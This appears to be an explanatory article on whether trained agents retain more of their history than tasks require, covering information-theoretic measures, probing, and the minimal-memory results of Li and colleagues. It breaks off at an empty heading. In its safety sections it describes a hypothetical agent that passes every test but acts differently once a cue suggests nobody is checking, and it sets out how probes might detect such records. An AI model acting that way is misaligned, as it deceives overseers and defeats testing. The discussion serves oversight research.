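# Do trained agents store more of their history than the task requires, and does it matter?

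## What does it mean for an agent to remember more than its task requires?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. A single observation rarely shows everything that matters, so most agents carry information forward from earlier steps. Training normally rewards results and does not directly penalize memory use, so an agent may also carry *excess history*, which is information about how it reached its present situation that has no bearing on doing the task well. Excess history interests people who work on AI safety because an agent can respond to something in its past only if a trace of it survives, and a surplus trace could in principle support behaviour that nobody intended.

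### A maze with one thing to remember

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) places an agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze. A road sign at the start shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction. The sign is visible only from the starting square, the corridor squares all look alike, and the junction looks the same wherever the goal is. A correct turn earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.1. Either turn ends the episode (one run through the maze), and the next begins with the goal on a random side. An agent that doesn't remember the sign when it reaches the junction can only guess, which earns 1.95 points on average. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version of the maze with a corridor of length ten, for both recurrent and transformer agents.

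The points are the *reward*, which training pushes the agent to collect. The agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode: the sign, each view of the corridor, and each step east. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) defines as a mapping from histories to actions.

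Most of an agent's history is usually redundant. The *task state* consists of the facts about the present situation that determine what can happen next and what earns reward. In the maze, these are the agent's square and the side the goal is on. Once the task state and the next action are known, the rest of the history doesn't help predict what follows. This is the *Markov property*. Langdon, Song and Niv, in *Uncovering the ‘state’* (2019), illustrate it with a drive to work, where the chance of arriving on time after a given turn depends on where the car is now, not on how it got there. They add that the time and any road closures matter too, so those belong in the state.

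The maze agent's difficulty is that it cannot see the whole task state. After the first square, nothing in view shows where the goal is. The name for this is *partial observability*, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the standard remedy, which is to keep a *belief state*: a probability for each possible task state, given the history. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, the agent computes its new belief *b′* from the old belief *b* by

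*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s′*) · Σₛ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

Here *T* is the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′*, *O* is the chance of seeing *o* in *s′*, and ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. In the plain maze, this update changes the belief only once, at the sign, from one half for each side to certainty. The belief then stays there, because a view of the corridor is equally likely whichever side the goal is on.

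A maze with less reliable signs shows better what a belief state leaves out. Suppose there are three signs, each independently right nine times in ten. An agent that reads north, north, south should put the chance of a northern goal at 0.9, and so should an agent that reads south, north, north. The belief state omits the order of the signs because the agent doesn't need it. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that once an agent has the correct belief state, no further data about its past would raise its expected reward. This makes the belief state a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that serves a stated purpose as well as the whole history would.

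A belief over task states need not be the smallest such summary. It also tracks how far along the corridor the agent is, which the agent doesn't need to know if it simply walks east until the junction comes into view. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues studied, with a corridor of length 50, there are 102 task states before the episode ends. Identifying one of them takes about 6.7 bits, while remembering which way to turn takes one. But if later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, the predicted amount of reward still to come depends on the distance left to walk. A network trained to make that prediction can therefore use the agent's position even where the choice of action doesn't depend on it.

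### What counts as excess

*Required memory* is the least information about the past that an agent must carry to do its task, and *excess history* is anything else its memory holds about the past. To add an unneeded fact to the running example, we can widen the corridor to two lanes that merge at the junction and have a coin toss decide which lane the agent walks in. Once the agent reaches the junction, its lane is no longer part of its present position, only a fact about its past. Two episodes with the same sign but different lanes end in the same square, with the goal in the same place and the same rewards available. They are a *matched-state pair*, meaning two histories that reach one task state by different routes. At the junction the agent still needs to remember the sign but not the lane, so any memory of the lane is excess history.

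The coin toss prevents the agent from using its lane as memory. If the agent could choose its lane, it could walk on the left whenever the sign showed north, and its position would then store the sign's direction outside the network. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) guards against this by holding the player back for a while after the cue, so that its position cannot serve as a record. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, warn that a robot's policy can likewise encode what it needs in the robot's pose.

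What counts as excess can also change during an episode. Li and colleagues describe a robot that sees early on which side to grasp an object from and which slot to place it in. It must remember both facts until it grasps the object, then only the slot until it places the object, then neither. If the slot will come into view again before the robot needs it, the robot doesn't have to remember that either. In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each junction leads into another corridor with a new cue. The old cue becomes useless when the new corridor begins, so a trace of it that was required one step earlier is now excess. Any claim about excess history therefore has to specify a task, a purpose and a moment, and quantifying the excess requires more formal tools.

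### Where the memory sits

A recurrent network reads an episode one step at a time and passes a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. The update has the form *h*ₜ = *u*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ contains the newest observation and the action before it, and the network computes its output from *h*ₜ. The hidden state is the network's only record of earlier steps. If a fact never enters it, or a later update overwrites it, the network can't use that fact unless a later observation includes it again.

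Bakker used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells whose contents do not decay by themselves. Learned gates control what enters a cell, what the cell passes to the rest of the network, and when it resets. All ten training runs succeeded with corridors of up to 50 squares. The task required remembering only one bit, so the network, with three memory cells and twelve ordinary hidden units, had more capacity than it needed.

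It is harder to guess whether a network will fill spare capacity with history it doesn't need. Bakker thought that a network trained directly on reward might work out hidden facts only as far as doing so increases reward. Langdon and colleagues point out that an agent that separates situations by irrelevant details can still learn accurately, but much more slowly, because fewer of its experiences count as the same. Neither point obviously means that a network will erase a harmless detail once it performs well. In a second version of the maze, Bakker filled the corridor with random observations that were useless to the agent, and the recurrent networks did almost as well as before. This shows that they could act correctly despite the noise, but not whether traces of it remained in the hidden state.

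A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no such bottleneck. It receives the episode as a sequence of tokens, perhaps one for each observation and action, and passes every position through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and what one layer writes there persists unless a later layer deletes it. Information persists this way only across layers at the same position. Attention heads move information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to the stream at another, so in an agent they carry information from earlier steps to later ones.

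A search for excess history therefore has to examine the residual stream at the junction token. If the lane can be read there, and can't be inferred from the junction observation, then attention has carried it forward to the point where the agent decides. Finding the lane at the corridor tokens is almost no evidence about what training did, because it is available there as long as those tokens stay within the context (the stretch of sequence that the network can attend to).

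The usual tool for such a search is a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version. To look for the lane, an experimenter runs the trained agent through many episodes, saves the hidden state or residual stream at the junction each time, and labels each saved vector "left" or "right". A linear probe then learns one weight for each entry of the vector and predicts "left" if the weighted sum passes a threshold. The experimenter tests it on episodes it was not trained on, where guessing would be right half the time. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a more complex probe can work out or memorise the answer itself, though Belinkov (2021) reports disagreement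 about this in *Probing Classifiers*. He also stresses that even a successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found.

### Storing, using, wanting and deceiving

Suppose a probe reads the lane at the junction with 95% accuracy. This shows that the agent stores a piece of its past. That is a different claim from saying that the agent acts on its past, cares about it, or hides something because of it, though these claims are easy to confuse.

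The agent *uses* the lane if its action depends on its stored record of the lane. A *state swap* can test this by replacing the agent's memory at the junction with the memory from an episode in the other lane and checking whether the turn changes. An agent has a *path-dependent policy* if its rule for choosing actions differs between histories that end in the same task state. For example, it might always turn correctly after taking the left lane but turn wrongly one time in ten after taking the right. That difference could be a leftover of training with no further meaning. Path dependence can also be sensible when signs are unreliable. Two agents may stand at the same junction with the goal to the north, one having read "north" and the other "south", and it is reasonable for each to follow its sign. The informative comparisons are therefore between histories that support the same belief and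 end in the same task state.

("Path-dependent" has another use in AI safety. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, so that small changes in training could produce models that generalise differently. Here the term concerns episodes. The trained agent stays the same, and what varies is the route it took to its present situation.)

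Saying that an agent has a *path-dependent goal* is a stronger claim. Such a goal ranks outcomes partly by the route that led to them, so that reaching the goal by the left lane counts for more than reaching the same goal by the right. If the agent could choose its lane instead of having a coin toss decide, it would go out of its way to enter the left lane, and would look for another way in if the usual entrance were blocked. The one-in-ten quirk gives no reason to expect either behavior. Path-dependent goals are not sinister in general, since anyone who wants to win a race without cheating has one. Where the reward depends on the route, the relevant facts about the route are part of the task state, so the task requires remembering them. A preference about the route is worrying when the task never called for it.

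*Deceptive conditional behaviour* means acting well while some cue is absent and differently once it appears, in a way that misleads overseers. Acting on a past cue isn't enough to qualify. The successful maze agent sees a sign, walks the corridor in the same way whatever the sign showed, and then acts on what it saw, but it misleads nobody. If a painted mark appears on the corridor wall in some episodes but never during tests, an agent that turns correctly without the mark and heads somewhere else after passing it will pass every test and mislead the testers. The agent can do this even if its goal concerns only the future, using the mark just as evidence that nobody is checking.

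### Why look for the record

The safety argument is that an overseer with access to an agent's activations might find a record of its history before any test of behaviour revealed a problem. If an agent with fixed weights receives the same observation at the junction in two episodes but its action probabilities differ, its memory must differ, because nothing else that feeds into the action can. The record must therefore exist by the time the agent acts on it. It may also exist much earlier, either in the corridor, where the agent behaves the same way whatever the record contains, or in an earlier version of the agent, from a stage of training when nothing yet depended on it.

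Finding information in a network does not show that its task requires that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and much of that ability seems to have come from word encodings from the networks' earlier training. If trained agents also store a lot of unused information about their past, finding one more example should cause little alarm.

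A search for excess history can also miss the information that matters. Harmful behaviour could depend on the road sign, which the agent has to remember anyway, leaving no excess to find. In a transformer, information about the painted mark could stay at its own token until a late layer retrieves it when the agent acts. Training a probe to detect the mark requires labels, so the overseer must already suspect the mark.

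## How much history does a task require, and how is the excess measured?

Measuring excess history means subtracting what an agent needs to remember from what it does remember, with both in the same unit. The usual unit is the bit, and the usual measure is *entropy*. If a memory is in state *m* with probability *p*(*m*), its entropy is

*H* = −Σₘ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*)

The entropy of the memory is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its state. A memory with four equally likely states has 2 bits of entropy. The *conditional entropy* *H*(*A* | *B*) is the average uncertainty about *A* that remains once you know *B*.

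If an agent watches three flips of a coin whose bias it doesn't know, and every bias is equally likely beforehand, then zero, one, two and three heads are equally likely. Remembering the number of heads therefore takes 2 bits. Remembering the exact sequence takes 2.79 bits, because all heads and all tails each have probability 1/4 and each of the six mixed sequences has probability 1/12. The order doesn't help predict any later flip. For example, after *k* heads in three flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is (*k* + 1)/5 whatever order they came in. An agent that stores the order therefore carries 0.79 bits of excess history, and there is evidence that some trained networks do store it.

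### The requirement depends on the purpose

That calculation assumed that the agent had to predict the flips. If it only has to place one even-money bet on the fourth flip, it should bet on heads if it has seen at least two heads and on tails otherwise, so it needs to remember only 1 bit, which side to bet on. A memory of the order of the flips now holds 1.79 bits more than the task requires, and a memory of the number of heads holds 1 bit more. If the agent also has to estimate its chance of winning, it needs the number of heads again, because a bet on heads wins four times in five after three heads but only three times in five after two.

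Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put such purposes into a general scheme, which the same three researchers restated in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent sees the whole task state. An *abstraction* is a rule for treating some states as if they were the same. The scheme carries over to memory if we let each complete history play the part of a state, since the agent can't know more than its history. From the finest to the coarsest, the five abstractions preserve:

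- the reward and the chances of each next state, for every action
- the value of every action under every policy, where value means the total reward to expect
- the value of every action, assuming the best policy from then on
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

Walsh and colleagues give a small grid world in which the information an agent needs depends on what must be preserved. The agent has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter with a fixed penalty. Preserving the value of every action requires the colour, because it determines the value of the colour-changing action, even though that action is never worth taking. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X.

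An agent may need to keep more than X while it is learning a policy. Standard planning methods go wrong if they work with X alone, because states that share a best action can differ in value, and a planner that lumps them together misjudges future outcomes. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can also settle on a worse policy when it keeps only the best action, although it converges to an optimal one with any of the first three abstractions. A distinction that helped the agent learn may therefore have no use afterwards, and in the finished agent it is then excess.

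Walsh and colleagues add that methods which search directly for a good policy may still work with the coarsest abstraction. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*. They train the rule that updates the memory and the rule that chooses actions together, both only to increase reward. The more common approach trains the memory to predict future observations, which they point out may require a large memory and be hard to learn. On five tasks, their method outperformed two predictive methods with memories of comparable size. That fits the idea that prediction uses memory for things that reward doesn't depend on, but the scores don't show what either kind of memory contained.

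### Memory for predicting everything

The most demanding purpose is to predict everything observable. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, work out what it requires. They put two histories in the same group exactly when both give the same probabilities for every possible future, of any length:

*P*(future | *h*) = *P*(future | *h′*), for every future

These groups are the *causal states* of the process. Their entropy is called the *statistical complexity*, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes as the least information needed to reproduce the process.

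Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, so they are a sufficient statistic for prediction. This follows almost directly from the definition, because all the histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future, and knowing which one occurred doesn't improve the prediction.

Causal states are also minimal. If a summary grouped histories from two causal states together, its prediction for that group would blend two different distributions. A blend is more uncertain than its parts are on average, so the summary would predict worse than the causal states do. Each group in a summary that predicts equally well must therefore lie inside a single causal state, leaving aside histories with probability zero. *What Is a Macrostate?* calls the causal states the coarsest partition of histories that still predicts optimally.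 The current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so a recurrent network could in principle carry forward only the causal state.

The theory concerns processes that an observer watches without acting, and its main definitions use infinitely long pasts. The four possible counts after three flips are called *transient* causal states, which occur while the observer is still learning what sort of process it is. The observer would learn the bias itself from an infinite run of flips.

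Predicting observations can require more history than choosing actions. In the two-lane maze, suppose the wall beyond the junction is red in episodes that began in the left lane and blue in the others, and that the colour has no effect on reward. An agent that only has to turn correctly still doesn't need to know the starting lane at the junction. An agent that has to predict what it will see does need to know it, which takes 1 bit of memory. If a probe finds the starting lane in both agents, that information is excess history in the first and required memory in the second.

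### What an imitator has to carry

A summary can be sufficient for the present action and still leave out something that a later action needs. In the coin example, one bit is enough for a single bet, but not if more flips and another bet will follow. An agent that has seen three heads and an agent that has seen two heads and a tail would both bet on heads now. After two more tails, the first has seen three heads in five flips and should still bet on heads, while the second has seen only two and should switch to tails.

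Li and colleagues, whose grasping robot was an earlier example, build their measure of required memory around this problem. Their learner imitates an expert, so at every step it must reproduce the expert's probabilities for each action. They assume that the history determines those probabilities, so the expert has no information that the learner could never obtain.

The *behavioural quotient*, *G*, groups states that look the same to the learner and in which the expert has the same action probabilities. The present action alone requires *H*(*G* | *O*) bits of memory, where *O* is the current observation. If there are 32 equally likely hidden situations and the expert divides them into two classes of 16, the learner needs only 1 of the 5 bits that identify the situation.

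This quantity is zero while the grasping robot waits, because the expert waits in the same way whatever the cues were. But the robot will later need to know both the grasp side and the slot. If each has two equally likely options and the two are independent, the robot must store 2 bits until the grasp, 1 bit from then until the placement, and 0 bits afterward.

To capture this, Li and colleagues define when a memory may treat two histories as the same. They call such histories *compatible* and work backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, two histories are compatible if they have the same observation and the same behavioural class. At an earlier step *t*,

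*h* ~ₜ *h′* if both have the same observation and behavioural class now, and *hu* ~ₜ₊₁ *h′u* for every *u* that can follow both

Here *u* is one further step, consisting of an action and the next observation, and *hu* is the history *h* with that step added. Two waiting histories that differ only in the slot pass the first test, but the same sequence of steps can lead from both to the moment of placement, where the expert acts differently. They are therefore incompatible at that moment and at every earlier step back to the cue.

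The restriction to continuations "that can follow both" histories is why the robot can forget a slot that it will see again before the placement. The observation that shows the slot differs between the two histories, so no shared continuation leads to a conflict. Causal states still have to retain the slot, because they must predict everything the robot will observe, including the slot itself.

Theorem 1 in their paper covers the case where compatibility is *transitive*, meaning that if *h₁* is compatible with *h₂* and *h₂* with *h₃*, then *h₁* is also compatible with *h₃*. The histories then fall into clean classes, written Γ, and the least memory that lets a learner reproduce the expert exactly throughout the episode is

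*H*(Γ | *O*) ≥ *H*(*G* | *O*)

For the first half of the proof, suppose that a memory reproduces the expert perfectly and that two histories leave it in the same state with the same observation. The learner will act identically after both, so the expert must as well. If the same next step follows both histories, the memory updates to the same state in both cases, and the argument repeats until the end of the episode. The two histories must therefore be compatible. This means histories from different classes never share both a memory state and an observation, so the state and observation together determine Γ. The memory must then hold at least *H*(Γ | *O*) bits.

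The second half shows that this much memory is enough by using the classes as the memory. Compatibility guarantees that after any next step, all members of a class that can continue that way end up in the same new class. The learner can therefore update from class to class without knowing which history occurred, and it uses the minimum memory at every step simultaneously.

Compatibility isn't always transitive, because two histories with no continuation in common are automatically compatible. In one example, *h₂* shares no continuation with *h₁* or *h₃*, while *h₁* and *h₃* share one that requires a different action after each. A memory can merge *h₂* with either of the others but can't merge all three. If the three are equally likely, the minimum entropy is 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 for keeping them all apart. Finding the minimum in such cases requires searching over possible groupings,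 and an exact search is practical only for small problems. For some larger ones, Li and colleagues establish the minimum by finding a grouping whose entropy matches a proven lower bound.

### Subtracting the requirement

Let *C* be the contents of the learner's memory. The excess is then

*H*(*C* | *O*) − *H*(Γ | *O*) = *H*(*C* | Γ, *O*)

The information a memory holds minus the information it needs equals the uncertainty about its contents that remains once the required part is known. In the coin example, the order takes 2.79 bits and the count takes 2, a difference of 0.79 bits. Calculating the remaining uncertainty directly gives the same answer. Given the count, the order is uncertain only when there are one or two heads. This happens half the time and leaves three equally likely orders, so the remaining uncertainty is half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

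The equation holds only if the memory contains everything it should. Without that condition the right-hand side gains a second term:

*H*(*C* | *O*) − *H*(Γ | *O*) = *H*(*C* | Γ, *O*) − *H*(Γ | *C*, *O*)

The last term is the shortfall, the required information that the memory has lost. A maze agent might reach the junction remembering its lane but not the road sign. It needs 1 bit and carries 1 bit, so the subtraction gives zero excess, although everything in its memory is excess. Li and colleagues therefore test sufficiency first. A training run passes if its memory accounts for more than 90% of the required information at the steps they check, and they treat a low total as a sign of little excess only in runs that pass.

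The measurement also has to cover all of the memory. The learner is a recurrent network that carries only one code from each step to the next, usually from a list of 16. Counting how often each code occurs gives the entropy. When a GRU (a recurrent network similar to an LSTM) kept its usual continuous hidden state and only a discrete readout of it was measured, the readout showed 1.06 bits on the robot task, where 2 were required. The policies still succeeded at least 97% of the time, because the missing history was in the part of the hidden state that the readout didn't cover.

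Sometimes the missing part is stored outside the network. One policy stored the slot in the robot's posture, and the arm's positions for the two slots drifted about 2 cm apart during transport. In another task, the robot lifted an object to weigh it, put it down, and later had to act on the weight. In the first recordings, a classifier could identify the weight class from the observations during the wait 88.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The arm sagged under heavier objects and set them down slightly further forward, so an object's position on the table indicated its weight. Once the researchers returned each object to a fixed position, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

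### What the trained networks carried

The main results of Li and colleagues, in bits:

| Task and moment | Training | Required | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mass with 512 values, during the grasp | Imitation | 0 | 0.03 |
| Same | Imitation plus identifying the mass | 0 | 8.71 |
| Grasp side and slot, before the grasp | Imitation | 2 | 2.00 |
| Same, after the grasp | Imitation | 1 | 1.38 |
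| Same with a longer wait, after the grasp | Imitation plus predicting later actions | 1 | 2.14 |
| Same | As above, with prediction phased out | 1 | 1.17 |
| Three bits to recall, after the question | Imitation, with or without prediction | about 1 | 2.69 |

Every row except the second is an average over only the runs that passed the sufficiency test. Most of the training included a mild penalty on the entropy of the code.

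In the hidden-mass task, an early signal indicates which of up to 512 masses an object has. The mass affects how the arm moves but not the expert's choices, so imitation requires no memory of it. All eight runs passed and carried at most 0.10 bits during the grasp, whether there were 4 possible masses or 512. The penalty on memory doesn't seem to explain this, since the figure was still 0.10 bits with 512 masses and no penalty, though a list of 16 codes caps the memory at 4 bits in any case.

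A result of zero could mean that the network never learned to remember anything at that stage. A second task guards against this by making the expert's grasp depend on which quarter of a hidden range a value falls in, so the network must remember exactly 2 bits. As the number of possible values rose from 32 to 512, the information in the full history grew from 6 bits to 10, while the networks that passed still retained only 2.00 to 2.03 bits.

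For the networks in the second row of the table, Li and colleagues required the same code to identify the mass as well, and enlarged the list of codes to make room. The memory grew from 2.25 bits with 4 masses to 8.71 bits with 512. These networks also controlled the robot badly, but the larger memory alone does not explain why. When the researchers gave the identification task its own code, success returned to between 90% and 97%, with 4.1 to 6.0 extra bits in the second code.

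A corridor task separates prediction from action more cleanly. A hidden drift pushes the agent sideways by one of five amounts at each step, and the expert ignores it. A network trained to predict only the expert's future actions kept 0.01 bits of information about the drift, while one also trained to predict future observations kept 0.85 bits.

The networks stored more excess information once a fact was no longer needed. After the grasp, the robot needs only the slot, which takes 1 bit, but the networks stored 1.38 bits with the penalty and 1.53 without it. A stronger penalty reduced this to 1.26, but success fell from 97% to 70%. An existing benchmark called the memory chain shows a larger surplus. The network sees two or three bits at the start, waits, and then learns which one it has to repeat. From that point it needs only one bit, yet networks that had memorised three still stored 2.69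 on average. They learn which bit to repeat only at the final step, so the penalty could encourage forgetting the others only during that step.

The most informative surplus appeared when Li and colleagues added a training signal to make learning easier. Networks trained by imitation alone often failed to hold a cue over a long wait, so the added signal trained them to also predict what the expert would do at a random later step. In the hardest version of the task, which used camera images, six of eight networks trained with this signal kept the required facts on held-out runs, compared with none of eight trained without it. But if the signal stayed on until the end of training, the memory after the grasp held about twice what the task required.

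About half the surplus, 0.56 of 1.16 bits, concerned where the object had been at the start of the episode, while the old grasp cue accounted for at most 0.02 bits. The expert moves in straight lines, and the length of each movement depends on that starting position, which is no longer visible. Knowing the position helps predict the expert's movements but isn't needed to choose the slot. When the researchers removed the variation in starting position and trained new networks, the surplus fell to 0.23 bits. Keeping the variation but phasing out the prediction signal later in training reduced the surplus to about 0.17 bits.

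So at least part of this excess was memory required for another task the network was trained to do. That is easier to explain than a general tendency to store too much, and it suggests checking everything a network was trained to do before interpreting a surplus. It doesn't explain every case, because the memory chain left a surplus whether or not training included prediction. Li and colleagues don't claim that the two kinds of surplus have the same cause.

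### What the measure leaves out

Li and colleagues compute the exact requirements for small symbolic models of the tasks. They reduce each observation to a few symbols, such as the phase of the task and which cues are visible, and list every history that can occur. The object's starting position isn't among the symbols, so it counts as excess, even though it affects the robot's precise movements.

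The requirement is also relative to one fixed expert. An agent trained on reward could learn any of several good policies, and some need less memory than others. The definition also treats any history that affects the expert's actions as required, even when those actions are mistakes. Suppose an expert in the two-lane maze turned the wrong way one time in ten after walking in the right-hand lane. Anyone imitating it would then be required to remember the lane, and a perfect copy would show no excess. A study of whether surplus history goes with unwanted behaviour has to take the requirement from the task, because a requirement taken from the agent's own behaviour would hide the cases where the two occur together.

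Finally, the networks in which Li and colleagues can count bits learn less well than the ones people normally use. None of their 32 runs on the memory chain with two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps passed the test. On a T-maze with a corridor of length 100, all eight of their compact networks failed with every training method they tried, while an ordinary GRU with 128 hidden units succeeded in seven of eight runs. Transformers with access to the full history also made the required decisions, but Li and colleagues left them out of the comparison because the history stays available outside any code that could be measured. Bits are also hard to count in an ordinary hidden state, because it is a vector of continuous numbers and the count depends on how finely one reads them.

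## What does it take to show that stored history is learned and used?

Bits are hard to count in an ordinary hidden state, so most researchers train probes on it instead. If a probe can read the starting lane at the junction, that alone doesn't show that training taught the agent to keep the lane or that the agent uses it. Networks retain a lot of information about their past inputs without having learned to, and often nothing they do depends on it.

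### What an untrained network already stores

Suppose a recurrent network has random weights and nobody ever trains it. Each observation still changes the hidden state, and part of that change carries over to the next step. This is easiest to see in a linear network that starts from zero and updates by *h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *o*ₜ. Its hidden state is

*h*ₜ = Σₖ *A*ᵗ⁻ᵏ *B* *o*ₖ

where *k* runs over all the steps so far. Every past observation is still in the sum, multiplied by *A* once for each step since it occurred. If *A* shrinks everything by 1% per step, an observation from 100 steps ago remains at 37% of its original size. Engineers use this in *reservoir computing*, where a random recurrent network serves as a reservoir of past inputs and training changes only the layers that read it. For probing, the *reservoir effect* means that a probe can recover past events from a hidden state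 that no training has shaped.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested how far this holds in agents. They used GRUs and linear recurrent units (LRUs), in which each entry of the hidden state fades and rotates at its own fixed rate. In the frozen agents, the recurrent units kept their random starting weights, and training changed only the surrounding layers: an input layer for observations, a "mixer" after each recurrent unit, and the final layers that choose actions. This froze 70% of the weights in the GRU agents for discrete tasks.

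The purest test of memory in the experiments was a one-bit version of the memory chain, in which the agent must repeat a cue after a set number of blank steps. The experiments also included three sets of control tasks that hide part of the situation, for example by showing a simulated robot's joint positions but not its speeds.

| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
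| Longest delay with perfect recall, in steps | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Mean return, 18 POPGym settings | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Mean return, 7 simulated robot settings | 832 | 792 | 843 | 773 |
| Mean return, 4 games played from images | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

These averages include some tasks that hardly test memory. In one card-guessing task, every agent scored about 0.5, including one with no memory. But in the easiest version of a task that requires repeating an earlier observation, all four recurrent agents scored 1.00 and the memoryless one scored −0.36. In the medium version, the frozen LRU scored 0.98 and the trained GRU scored −0.39, so the type of unit mattered far more there than whether it was trained.

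Freezing did lower scores on some tasks. The GRU's score fell from 1.00 to 0.70 on the hardest version of a pole-balancing task, and from 900 to 680 on a running task that showed only positions. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting and at accumulating evidence. Those tasks require an agent to combine observations as they arrive, and there is no particular reason to expect a random network to do that well.

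The frozen agents were also partly trained. The trained input layer could amplify the cue before it entered the random memory, and freezing the mixers as well lowered the LRU's POPGym average from 0.46 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues also did not probe for facts the tasks didn't need. Still, their output layers learned from reward alone to recover a cue seen 256 steps earlier. Training a probe should be easier, because it gets the right answer for every training example. If a probe can read the lane from a trained agent after a corridor of 50 squares, the lane may well have been readable before training.

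### Transformers may lose almost nothing

Transformers give a probe even more to find. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider the usual kind of language model, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They assume a finite vocabulary, a limited context and smooth activation functions. The starting weights come from any continuous random distribution, and training takes any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that, with probability one, any two different token sequences *s* and *s′* that fit in the context produce different vectors at the last token:

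*s* ≠ *s′* ⟹ *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s′*; *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the trained weights and *r* for the last token's vector after the final layer. A function is *injective* if it never gives two different inputs the same output.

The proof fixes two sequences and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the sequences different vectors, for example by making one attention head copy information from the first token where they differ. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both sequences the same vector. Training could in principle move the weights into the zero-volume set, but a gradient step almost never collapses a region with volume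 into a set without it, so the probability stays at zero.

Because computers round numbers, Nikolaou and colleagues also checked existing models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no match. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair differed by only 0.001 after the first layer and by 0.62 after the last.

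Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed 100 prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error. This is limited evidence about memory, because the method uses the vectors at every position, trying candidate tokens at each until one matches. Each token is easy to read at its own position, as with the corridor tokens in the maze. Recovering a whole prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

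The theorem also depends on the inputs being discrete tokens. Layers such as attention and normalization discard information about arbitrary continuous inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only in an "input-restricted sense". An agent that takes in raw camera images would need a separate argument, as would one whose early observations have dropped out of its context.

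A transformer that sees the two-lane maze as tokens and keeps the whole episode in context will almost certainly have different junction vectors in left-lane and right-lane episodes, even if it has never been trained. Testing whether the activations contain the lane therefore gives the same result for every such agent, so we can't learn anything about a particular agent from it.

Raw measures of information have the same defect. The *mutual information* between a history and the activations is the average drop in uncertainty about the history once you know the activations. If every history produces different activations, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the history. With two equally likely signs and two equally likely lanes, that is 2 bits, and the task requires only 1. The excess is therefore 1 bit both before and after training, even if the lane affects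 only the fifth decimal place of the activations.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if an ordinary feedforward network's activation function always increases with its input, the mutual information between the network's inputs and a hidden layer is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. Earlier studies had reported that it fell during training, but they had sorted each neuron's output into bins, and their results depended on the width of the bins. In an example with 4,096 inputs, the estimate stays at 12 bits throughout training if the bins are narrow enough. The fall measured with wider bins reflected clustering, as the layer's outputs for inputs of the same class moved closer together.

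Goldfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by adding random noise to every neuron, so that differences much smaller than the noise no longer count. The measure then depends on the amount of noise, but the noise is part of how the network runs rather than added during analysis. The discrete code that Li and colleagues used also avoids the problem, provided that no memory bypasses the code.

### Information that a limited reader can use

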